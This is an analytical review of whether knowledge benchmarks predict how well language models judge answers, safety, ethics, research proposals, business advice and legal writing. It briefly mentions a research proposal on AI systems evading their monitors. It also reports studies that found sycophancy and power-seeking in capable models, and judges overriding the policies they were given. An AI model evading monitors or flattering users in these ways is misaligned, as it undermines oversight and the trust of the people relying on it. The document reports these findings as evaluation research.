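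That difference overstates how much knowledge helps a judge. The questions a judge can answer tend to be easy, so other models usually get them right too. Judges also tend to approve too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, all 11 judges did so, by 11 to 22 percentage points. A judge that approves most answers will do well on easy questions even if it knows nothing about them.

A judge can be more accurate on questions it can solve even if its knowledge doesn't affect its verdicts. Suppose it grades 100 answers to questions it can solve, 80 of them right, and 100 answers to questions it can't solve, 40 of them right. If it approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones in both groups, it will be accurate 80% of the time on the questions it can solve and 60% of the time on the others.

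Partial correlation is a way to remove this effect. For each answer, the tester records three facts as 1 or 0: whether the judge can solve the question (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the answer it judged was right (A). The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair. In the example, the correlation is 0.22 between G and J, 0.41 between G and A, and 0.53 between J and A. If solving and judging were connected only through the correctness of the answer, their correlation would be 0.41 × 0.53, or 0.22. The tester subtracts this product from the actual correlation and rescales the result:

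partial correlation = (r<sub>GJ</sub> − r<sub>GA</sub> × r<sub>JA</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>GA</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>JA</sub>²)]

In the example the partial correlation is 0, which is right for a judge that made no use of its knowledge.

For real judges, the link between answering a question correctly and judging answers to it correctly was usually positive but weak. Lin and colleagues' main results give 33 values for this link, one for each judge on each of MMLU-Pro, school maths and a set of writing tasks. Of these, 25 are below 0.3 and the other eight are between 0.3 and 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, they range from 0.13 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its ability to answer.

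I think even these numbers don't support such a strong reading, because two yes-or-no variables can have a low correlation despite a large difference in accuracy.

The model at the start of this section judges correctly 80% of the time when it knows the answer and 50% of the time when it doesn't, yet the correlation between knowing the answer and judging correctly is only 0.30. Pooling right and wrong answers also hides part of the effect. A judge inclined to approve answers will usually be correct about right ones whether or not it knows the answer, so knowledge should matter mainly for catching wrong ones.

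Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values were now above 0.5, so judging followed knowledge more closely, though it did not necessarily become more accurate. A judge that compares answers with its own will do better when its own answer is right, but when its answer is wrong, it may reject right answers that don't match it. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary prompting only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions themselves. The method makes a knowledge benchmark a better guide to choosing a judge, but partly because it makes judges that know little perform even worse.

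### Supplying the answer

The effect of knowledge is easier to see when every comparison contains one right answer and one wrong one, because a lenient judge then has no advantage. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) built such comparisons from six models' 1,200 responses to 160 business and finance questions, written by financial professionals, and 40 maths and reasoning questions. Human experts labelled each response three times, and the study excluded the 14% on which the labels gave no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

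Without a reference answer, GPT-4o agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, kappa fell from 0.67 to −0.08, which is no better than chance. These differences look much larger than the nine-point difference for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that a model can rarely answer an open-ended finance question correctly by luck, so a correct answer is better evidence that it knew the answer.

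GPT-4o judged responses poorly on questions it had got wrong mainly because it lacked the correct answer. When it had a reference answer written by an expert, its kappa on those questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so it could follow the responses well enough to judge them, even if they were longer or more confusing than others. When it used its own answer as the reference, kappa rose to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell to 0.16 on the others, as one would expect from Lin and colleagues' results.

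With good references, a weak judge can do better than a strong judge without them. Qwen2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 68%. When the judges marked responses one at a time, Qwen with expert references reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the rest. GPT-4o without references reached 0.46 and 0.16.

But the references have to be correct. The maths and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, which supplies reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. In their tests on questions that GPT-4o could answer, overall kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had altered to make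 them wrong. The developer with the chemistry tutor might therefore get more from paying a chemist to check model-written answers to common questions than from finding a judge with a higher GPQA score.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

Knowledge can also make a judge worse at following a reference. Krumdick and colleagues noticed that judges sometimes recognised an altered reference as wrong and marked the response by their own knowledge instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (January 2026) tested this systematically in *Judging Against the Reference*, using 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and asked the judge to mark answers against it. In one example, they replaced the name of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, who was not a footballer.

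With the original references, GPT-4o correctly marked 98.5% of answers to a set of science questions. With random wrong references, it marked only 49.8% in line with the reference. Half of the answers matched the wrong reference and half matched the original one, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o may have come close to doing that, rejecting some answers because they didn't match the reference and others because it knew they were false. The biggest falls in accuracy did come from judges rejecting answers that matched the reference they were given. Plausible wrong references lowered accuracy less, and GPT-4o scored 77.1% with them.

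Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges' own knowledge caused these errors. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. It fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and less for facts that change quickly, about which a model's stored knowledge is probably weaker. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, Qwen3 30B lost more accuracy than Qwen3 4B on one of the sets.

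Some models avoid most of the problem. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set, and the version of Qwen3 30B that reasons at length before answering scored 85.2% on the science questions with random wrong references, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version. But prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the loss from plausible wrong references while increasing the loss from random ones on the science questions from 49 to 66 points. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced that loss only to 34 points.

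Overriding a reference is a mistake in some judging tasks but not in others. A judge that overrides one of the faulty references in MT-Bench may give the right verdict. But if the answer has changed since the judge was trained, such as who holds a political office, overriding the reference produces a wrong verdict. A judge therefore needs some ability to detect when its own knowledge is less reliable than the reference. Lee and colleagues' test doesn't measure this ability, because the judge was always supposed to follow the reference.

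### Errors a model can and can't fix

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) shows what a more recent model can and can't do in longer, more realistic tasks. The researchers took responses to 500 hard requests, mostly about software, maths and logic, and made four versions of each with different kinds of error. In one example, they changed a database command that should delete only inactive users so that it deleted every user. They then asked two models to improve the responses, with and without feedback explaining what was wrong.

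Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without feedback and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. At those rates, being able to fix another 10% of the errors would add only about 1.6 points to its accuracy as a judge. Gemini is much stronger than the models Sun and colleagues tested, but it still failed to choose the corrected revision in about one in eight cases where it could fix the error itself.

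The two groups of errors probably differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the 15.5-point difference. An AI judge also decided which revisions had fixed the error. Its decisions agreed well with human labels on the planted errors (kappa = 0.81), but any mistake it made could put a pair in the wrong group or count the wrong revision as correct.

Style seems to explain some of the remaining mistakes in judging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the original responses with almost identical versions containing planted errors. It preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. They then gave it 205 pairs of revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, one made with feedback and one without. Only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, but the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. These errors were unusually hard, but that can't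 fully explain the drop, because even if every failure in the earlier comparison had involved one of these 205 cases, the judge would have preferred the original in more than three-quarters of them. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone, formatting and structure, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favoured such changes over corrections.

Knowing the answer to a question makes a model more likely to judge responses to it correctly, but the model also has to recall or work out that answer while judging, check the response against it, and give errors more weight than good presentation. A knowledge benchmark tests only whether the model can produce the answer when asked directly.

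## Does knowledge predict how well a model judges safety and ethics?

To decide whether a chatbot should answer a request, a safety judge has to understand the request and then apply a rule about what is acceptable. It may misunderstand a request that contains slang it has never seen, or understand the request but apply the wrong rule, because companies and countries set different ones. For example, many Arabic-speaking countries treat a request about alcohol as unsafe, while most other places don't. A knowledge benchmark could plausibly predict how well a judge understands requests, but it is less obvious why it would predict how well the judge follows the rule a particular company or country has set.

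### Knowledge scores and safety verdicts

Alloula, Licini and colleagues, of Oxford and the AI company Cohere, studied both abilities in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They had 13 models classify material as safe or unsafe and compared the verdicts with human labels. There were three datasets:

- MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. About half require local knowledge, and the safe requests closely resemble unsafe ones.
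- NovelPrompts has 194 English requests, each with a word, meaning or event too recent for most of the models to have met in training.
- The third dataset is a sample of 1,000 items from Sorry-Bench, a public test in which the judge decides whether a chatbot complied with an unsafe request.

For the first two datasets, professional annotators applied a written policy on misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. The policy permits neutral information on every subject except child sexual exploitation.

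Three of the 13 judges, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, are models trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Alloula and colleagues excluded them from the comparison between judging and knowledge because they aren't designed for other tasks, so their scores on a general quiz would mean little. That left ten general-purpose models, ranging from Cohere's 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

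The correlation between judging and knowledge, as measured by a short version of MMLU and the multilingual Global MMLU, averaged 0.62 on MultilingualPrompts and 0.68 on NovelPrompts. Instruction-following scores had no significant correlation with judging on any dataset. Because no benchmark predicted judging consistently across all three datasets, Alloula and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities don't indicate how well it judges.

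Ten models are too few to support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.62 just misses statistical significance at that sample size, and its 95% interval (roughly, the range of true correlations that fit the data) runs from about −0.02 to 0.90. This result is therefore consistent with anything from no link to a very strong one. The interval for 0.68 runs from about 0.09 to 0.92, which excludes zero. Both intervals are approximate because each figure is an average of several correlations.

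*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models on a range of capability benchmarks and found an average correlation of about 0.68 between pairs of them. On that evidence, the correlation of 0.62 between knowledge and safety judging is about as strong as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks. It is still too weak for choosing a judge, because it accounts for only 38% of the variation between models.

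The most striking counterexample is Tiny Aya, which had the best score of any model on the Korean part of Global MMLU but was the worst judge of the Korean requests. A developer who used that score to choose a judge would have picked the worst one. But it's hard to believe that a model this small knew more than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), Tiny Aya scored 64.9% on a reading test in Korean, compared with 84.1% for Qwen3 4B, another small model. Its Global MMLU score may reflect training on similar questions more than knowledge.

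How well a model judged one kind of request poorly predicted how well it judged another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges on MultilingualPrompts but had the best score on NovelPrompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in Korean but the seventh best in Japanese. Alloula and colleagues found only weak correlations between scores on the datasets, and none were significant.

If the tasks had only knowledge in common, we would expect weak correlations between them. The correlation between judging on MultilingualPrompts and on NovelPrompts would be about 0.62 × 0.68, or 0.42, which a sample this small can't distinguish from zero. In the study of Korean judging described earlier, a test of judging in English predicted Korean judging better than a knowledge test did. But for safety, a judging test that uses the wrong kind of request may predict judging no better than MMLU does.

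### Missing facts and unfamiliar rules

Some of the judges' mistakes on NovelPrompts came from missing knowledge. Alloula and colleagues gave the judges a short explanation of each new term, for instance that "Bombakhalas" describes something crazy that is about to finish. The explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06, from about 0.57 to 0.63. Command A and Llama 3.1 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

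The judges seem to have used the content of the explanations, because explanations taken from other requests had little effect. Judges were also more likely to change a verdict when the request contained rare words. Explaining regional terms in MultilingualPrompts did not consistently help, probably because most of the models already knew the terms. So a developer can partly make up for a judge's missing knowledge with a sentence or two of background, although a judge with an F1 of 0.63 still makes many errors.

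The judges made other mistakes because they failed to apply the policy in the prompt. Removing the policy changed average accuracy by no more than about two points. The judges had probably learned a similar policy in training and were applying that instead.

To check, Alloula and colleagues changed the policy. Under one version, all information about self-harm was safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under a stricter version, any mention of the five subjects was unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%, and their accuracy fell by as much as 15 points.

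The judges had much less trouble with a strange rule unrelated to safety. When the prompt defined only ball sports as unsafe, most of them classified more than 95% of a set of harmless texts correctly. They also adapted better to the two altered policies when the prompt asked them to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" and didn't mention safety, making more than twice as many of the required changes.

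But the new wording didn't always improve accuracy. Under the policy on self-harm and sex, balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on safe items and on unsafe ones) rose from 57.5% to 68.1% on MultilingualPrompts. Under the stricter policy, it rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%. When the judges also saw the chatbot's reply, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, so the wording must have led judges to change some correct verdicts.

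More knowledge wouldn't have fixed these errors, because the judges had been given the policy. Lee and colleagues similarly found that judges overrode the reference answers they were supposed to follow. A developer may want its model to keep treating dangerous content as unsafe whatever the prompt says, so resistance to a new policy isn't always a defect. But a company that writes its own policy may get verdicts that follow the AI developer's policy instead.

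GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, although both were leading models of late 2025. Adaptability also did not correlate significantly with accuracy under the original policy. A company with an unusual policy therefore has to test judges on that policy.

### How an ethics test becomes a knowledge test

Suppose a multiple-choice question describes a man who reads his sister's diary and asks whether he acted wrongly. The test needs an answer key, so its makers have to leave out cases on which reasonable people disagree. A model can then answer correctly by knowing what most people would say, as with MMLU's moral scenarios. The books and websites in its training data contain much evidence of this, so a model that learns more facts in general will tend to learn more about common moral opinions too.

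Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models tended to score higher on ETHICS, a test of how well models understand everyday moral norms. They combined each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, into a single number, which had a rank correlation of 0.82 with ETHICS scores. They cite a similar correlation, about 0.82, between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams that test much the same skills. A developer could therefore raise a model's ETHICS score just by making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents that kind of improvement as progress on safety.

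More capable models knew more about what people consider wrong, but they tended to do worse on tests of behaviour. MACHIAVELLI has models play text-based adventure games and measures how harmful and power-seeking their choices are. The correlation between capability and good behaviour in these games was about −0.5. Sycophancy here meant repeating the answer a user preferred, and the correlation between capability and avoiding it was −0.67.

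These models date from 2024 or earlier, and some were very weak. A weak model may seem less sycophantic only because it fails to notice which answer the user prefers. Even so, the results show that a model with a high score for moral knowledge can behave worse than one with a low score. Sycophancy is a serious fault in a judge, and it may explain why the models rejected correct truss calculations when a student insisted they were wrong.

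Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that the scenarios in multiple-choice ethics tests also usually highlight the morally relevant facts, and that few tests check whether a model notices that it needs more information. When they mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers and found that most relied on ready-made scenarios and scored models by whether their verdicts matched a supposedly correct answer.

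The format of a question can also affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A model whose choices change with the labels can't be relying only on moral considerations, however much it knows about ethics.

The philosopher Joshua May, researchers from Google DeepMind and others proposed better tests in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university. A model shows moral performance if it gives acceptable answers, but competence only if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. Existing tests can't establish competence, partly because the questions and experts' comments on them are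 probably in the models' training data.

May and colleagues recommend writing new cases and varying their details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should therefore change its verdict when the tester adds the party, but not when the tester only changes the day of the week. People still have to agree on which details matter, but that is often easier than agreeing on the verdict. May and colleagues also note that norms differ between cultures, so there may be no single set of cases that works everywhere.

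### Moral dilemmas without an answer key

In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues tried to measure moral reasoning without deciding which verdict was right. They recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Whether such expertise improves a person's moral judgement is a separate question. One dilemma is whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. A criterion might be that the response identifies everyone the decision affects. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a very damaging feature, to +3, for an essential one.

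The scores don't seem to depend on which side a response takes. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

Chiu and colleagues compared 14 reasoning models' scores on MoReBench with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a maths competition, a programming benchmark and a ranking by users' votes. They scored both the final answers and the thinking traces, which are the working a model writes before it answers. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for the traces and from −0.12 to 0.43 for the final answers. They conclude that benchmarks in maths, code and science don't predict moral reasoning.

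This sample is also too small to rule out a strong link. With 14 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.13 to 0.78. Most of the models were fairly capable, so the narrow range of ability may have weakened the correlations.

The trace scores also have problems. The largest model didn't come first in any of the five model families, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps and so meet more criteria. When Chiu and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The published traces of closed models also tend to be summaries, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces met only 27% of the criteria for logical reasoning, compared with 65% for the open model Qwen3 235B.

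Gemini's written answers give a very different impression of its moral reasoning. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared seven models on 100 of the dilemmas. They reported scores for each model's written answers and asked each model to write its own list of criteria, as the experts had. The middle column shows the percentage of the experts' criteria, by weight, that the model's list covered.

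| Model | Experts' criteria covered | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Each of the three leading models scored at least 9.8 points higher for its written answers than any of the four small ones. General ability therefore seems to predict moral reasoning when the models differ widely, even if it predicts little among strong models.

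The two groups' lists covered the experts' criteria about equally well, and Llama 3.1 8B covered more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have enough moral knowledge. If they are right, the small models gave worse answers because they used that knowledge less well, and a test of moral knowledge would not have shown the difference. However, an AI judge decided whether each list covered an expert's point, and a broadly worded criterion is easy to count as a match.

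The experts' criteria are also open to question. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of them were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, far more than the differences in score among the three leading models' answers.

Writing a good moral analysis is a different task from judging one. Chiu and colleagues tested judging separately when choosing a model to grade the benchmark. Two experts marked which criteria a set of responses met, and each candidate judge did the same for 7,176 response-criterion pairs. The 12 candidates in their main results had F1 scores between 73.7 and 77.5 out of 100. GPT-5 came first, but the much smaller GPT-5 nano did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chiu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, which came second with 76.3 and cost about an eightieth as much as GPT-5.

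The small differences suggest that a developer with a detailed rubric gains little from choosing the most knowledgeable judge. But the experts had already made the value judgements when they decided which considerations mattered and how much. The judges only had to recognise whether a response included those considerations, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge without a rubric.

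## Does knowledge predict a model's professional judgement and research taste?

Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing problems worth studying, designing experiments and interpreting the results. A research director who can fund only one of five proposals cannot look up the right choice. Lawyers, executives and doctors make similar decisions, often with incomplete information and with colleagues who would decide differently.

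Two tests of research taste from 2026 seem to have conflicting results. The best model was well behind human researchers on the August test, but the best model on the October test beat the human experts. Only the October test supports a link between research taste and general capability.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals. One was about whether an AI system could evade its monitors more easily after observing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four of them.

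At first, the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred a proposal to another written for the same question, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether this had helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was 68% across the revised preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Selecting confident preferences from before the discussion did little, with agreement of 59%. The 68% comes from just 65 comparisons, so it is imprecise too.

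Few of the disagreements came from missing knowledge. An AI model sorted the recorded discussions by cause and attributed 9% of disagreements to a researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work. Another 17% came from misreading a proposal. In 21% of cases the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 23% they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. Wider reading might have changed some of those expectations, but the researchers would still have had to decide how much weight to give novelty.

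For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time, though the estimate would have been between 70% and 82% if Baig and colleagues had dropped different pairs when trimming the set. The same researcher supplied 38 of the 92 right answers.

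Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. The margin of error is about ten points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from near chance to near 70%. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks. The much smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 56%.

The research taste scores may not contain a real ranking of the 19 models for a knowledge benchmark to predict. They average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If every model had guessed on 92 pairs, the standard deviation would have been about 5.2. The scores therefore can't show whether general capability is related to research taste.

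The scores also depend on the prompt. In the main results, the prompt asked each model to predict one particular researcher's preference. When it asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, tying with Haiku 4.5 for the best score under that prompt.

Some of the models' errors came from misapplied instructions. The researchers told judges to ignore how closely a proposal answered its question, since they considered every proposal close enough. The models had these instructions but often favoured the closer answer anyway, much as the safety judges in the last section failed to apply the policy in their prompts. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered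 the same question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

The newest models on TASTE date from July 2026, so the results don't include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Running experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured research taste by its results. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems on which a program can score any solution. The problems are secret, but the goal in a similar, discarded one was to choose which web pages to train a small language model on so that it would predict text in nine languages as accurately as possible.

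The test separates taste from programming skill by dividing the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, decides which experiment to run and what to conclude from the result. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. They repeat this until the Researcher has used 40 hours on one high-end AI chip or 120 hours have passed. The human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits.

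Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a compute multiplier, which compares how much chip time two researchers need to reach the same score. Suppose an expert scores 80 at the end of the 40 hours, and a model reaches 80 after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes at 70, which the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across runs and problems.

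At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the standard. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to that standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and a model's results vary greatly between them, but even the lower end is above the best expert attempt. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

Taste on this test rose with general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multipliers with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. They fitted one trend to models released before GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and another to models released from then on. The two trends together account for 95% of the variation in the multipliers on a logarithmic scale. Among the later models, the multiplier doubled with every 4.6-point increase in the index.

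That is good evidence of a link across generations of models, but when they fit release date in the same way, it accounts for 96% of the variation. Almost anything that improved steadily between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 would have correlated strongly with the multiplier. The trends also include only models that were among the best when they came out, so they can't show whether the most knowledgeable of several current models has the best taste.

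### Why the two tests disagree

A model gets a TASTE question right by matching a researcher's preference. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so a model that picked the more productive one would be marked wrong if the researcher preferred the other. TasteVal scores the solution itself, so a Researcher gets full credit for ideas that work, even if they look odd to experts.

The tests also differ in how much feedback they give. TASTE requires a single choice, while a Researcher in TasteVal that starts with a bad idea sees a poor result and can try something else. The choice in TASTE is about which problem is worth studying, whereas TasteVal supplies the problem.

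Jaffe and Sherburn ran two further experiments that help separate these explanations. In one, they hid the scores and the scoring method from two models on four of the problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few problems, neither fall is statistically significant, but clear feedback may have roughly doubled the multipliers. Feedback doesn't seem to explain the difference between the models, because Opus 5 was still more than nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5 without it.

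The other experiment tested individual judgements against outcomes. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and predicted the score each would get. They could also see earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. Newer models made smaller errors. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation would allow.

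So models have been getting better at one-off research judgements that can be checked against an outcome. That suggests the lack of feedback isn't the main reason for their poor results on TASTE. Either the researchers' preferences are too inconsistent to predict well, or choosing a research problem is a different skill from choosing an experiment. To find out which, someone would have to run projects like those in TASTE and measure what they produce. Baig and colleagues mention tests that use citations as the outcome, but a paper's citations also depend on its topic and the fame of its authors.

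Opus 5.5's win over the experts also has limits. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 AI solutions by originality, and none contained an important component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the human solutions. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models can evidently find good solutions faster than experts while being worse at telling a real improvement from luck.

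### Business decisions

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on 413 business problems. Forty-seven specialists wrote the problems, drawing on cases from their own careers in Europe and including local complications such as having to consult a German works council. Two specialists graded each answer against a general rubric and a checklist written by the problem's author. An answer passed if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist.

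Fable 5 passed 56.9% of the problems, GPT-5.5 passed 51.3% and Mistral Large passed 18.4%. Human answers to 33 of the problems passed 92.4% of the time, but this exaggerates the human advantage for two reasons. The people who wrote those answers had also written the problems and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten the problems, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist.

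The ratings are weak evidence of a link between knowledge and good advice. Graders rated whether each answer's facts and frameworks were correct, and this rating had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of their other ratings. For the reasoning rating, the correlation was 0.68. But each answer's ratings all came from one grader, and a grader who likes an answer overall may rate it higher on everything.

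The graders' disagreements also limit how precisely the test can rank models. When two specialists ranked the same answers, they put about 67% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.34). The results don't cover Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and current models may do better.

An executive usually has to work out what the problem is before anyone can write a checklist for it. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested whether models can identify the problem without a hint. In one case, a buyer offers to acquire a company but demands 60 days of exclusive negotiations and an answer within 48 hours. An experienced adviser would suspect that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer. Models tended to estimate the company's worth from its future cash flows and take the terms at face value. In another case, models drafted a plan to address an employee's poor performance without noticing that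 the employee was a legally protected whistleblower.

The best of 16 models, Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the 223 tasks. According to Maloo, the models could explain the relevant game theory concepts when asked directly. A knowledge benchmark that included those concepts would therefore give high scores to models that don't apply them unprompted. Sun and colleagues similarly found that models often misjudged answers to mathematics problems they could solve.

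Maloo's scoring gives zero to any answer that misses a core point, though answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria. The results don't seem to reflect a single general ability. The top two models both passed only 31.7% of the tasks that at least one of them passed. If the tasks had differed only in difficulty, the better model would have passed nearly every task the other did.

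The paper dates from April 2026. Opus 4.6 has had several successors since, so 27.9% probably understates what models can do now.

### Legal judgment

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, take a 50-question test of legal knowledge and then write a judgment in a sample case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 exam, and the official jury marked their work. The models could search a database of laws and rulings, but the researchers later repeated the knowledge test without it. They also had GPT-4o mark the written judgments, using the exam's criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

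| Model | Knowledge test, no database (%) | Knowledge test, with database (%) | Judgment, marked by jury (out of 100) | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 74 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B | 64 | 70 | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40% reflects a lack of time. It answered only 30 of the 50 questions before the test ended, and got 20 right.

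GPT-4.1 did best on both parts of the exam. Claude and Bielik, a small Polish model, tied on the knowledge test without the database, but the jury gave Claude nearly four times as many marks as Bielik for its written judgment. No model reached the pass mark of 50. The results show that two models with the same knowledge score can differ greatly in written work, but three models and one case are too few to establish how closely knowledge and legal judgement are related in general.

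GPT-4o gave each of the three models 28 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while the jury gave them all zero, partly because they cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions. GPT-4o's marks for the best and worst judgments were five apart, compared with 29 for the jury's. GPT-4o also ranked Claude above GPT-4.1.

GPT-4o did this badly even with a correct analysis to refer to, although correct references had greatly improved its verdicts on the finance questions described earlier. A marker can often check a finance answer by comparing one figure or conclusion with the reference, but has to follow the whole argument of a legal judgment, because it can reach the right result by bad reasoning. The jury remarked that GPT-4.1's judgment looked authentic at first glance. All four models are now well out of date, and newer ones may be better at both writing judgments and marking them.

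In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how lawyers and more recent models judge legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions of documents for 30 tasks, such as an email telling a client what a company may not do between signing and completing a merger. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions using an expert's detailed rubric or compared them two at a time. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience.

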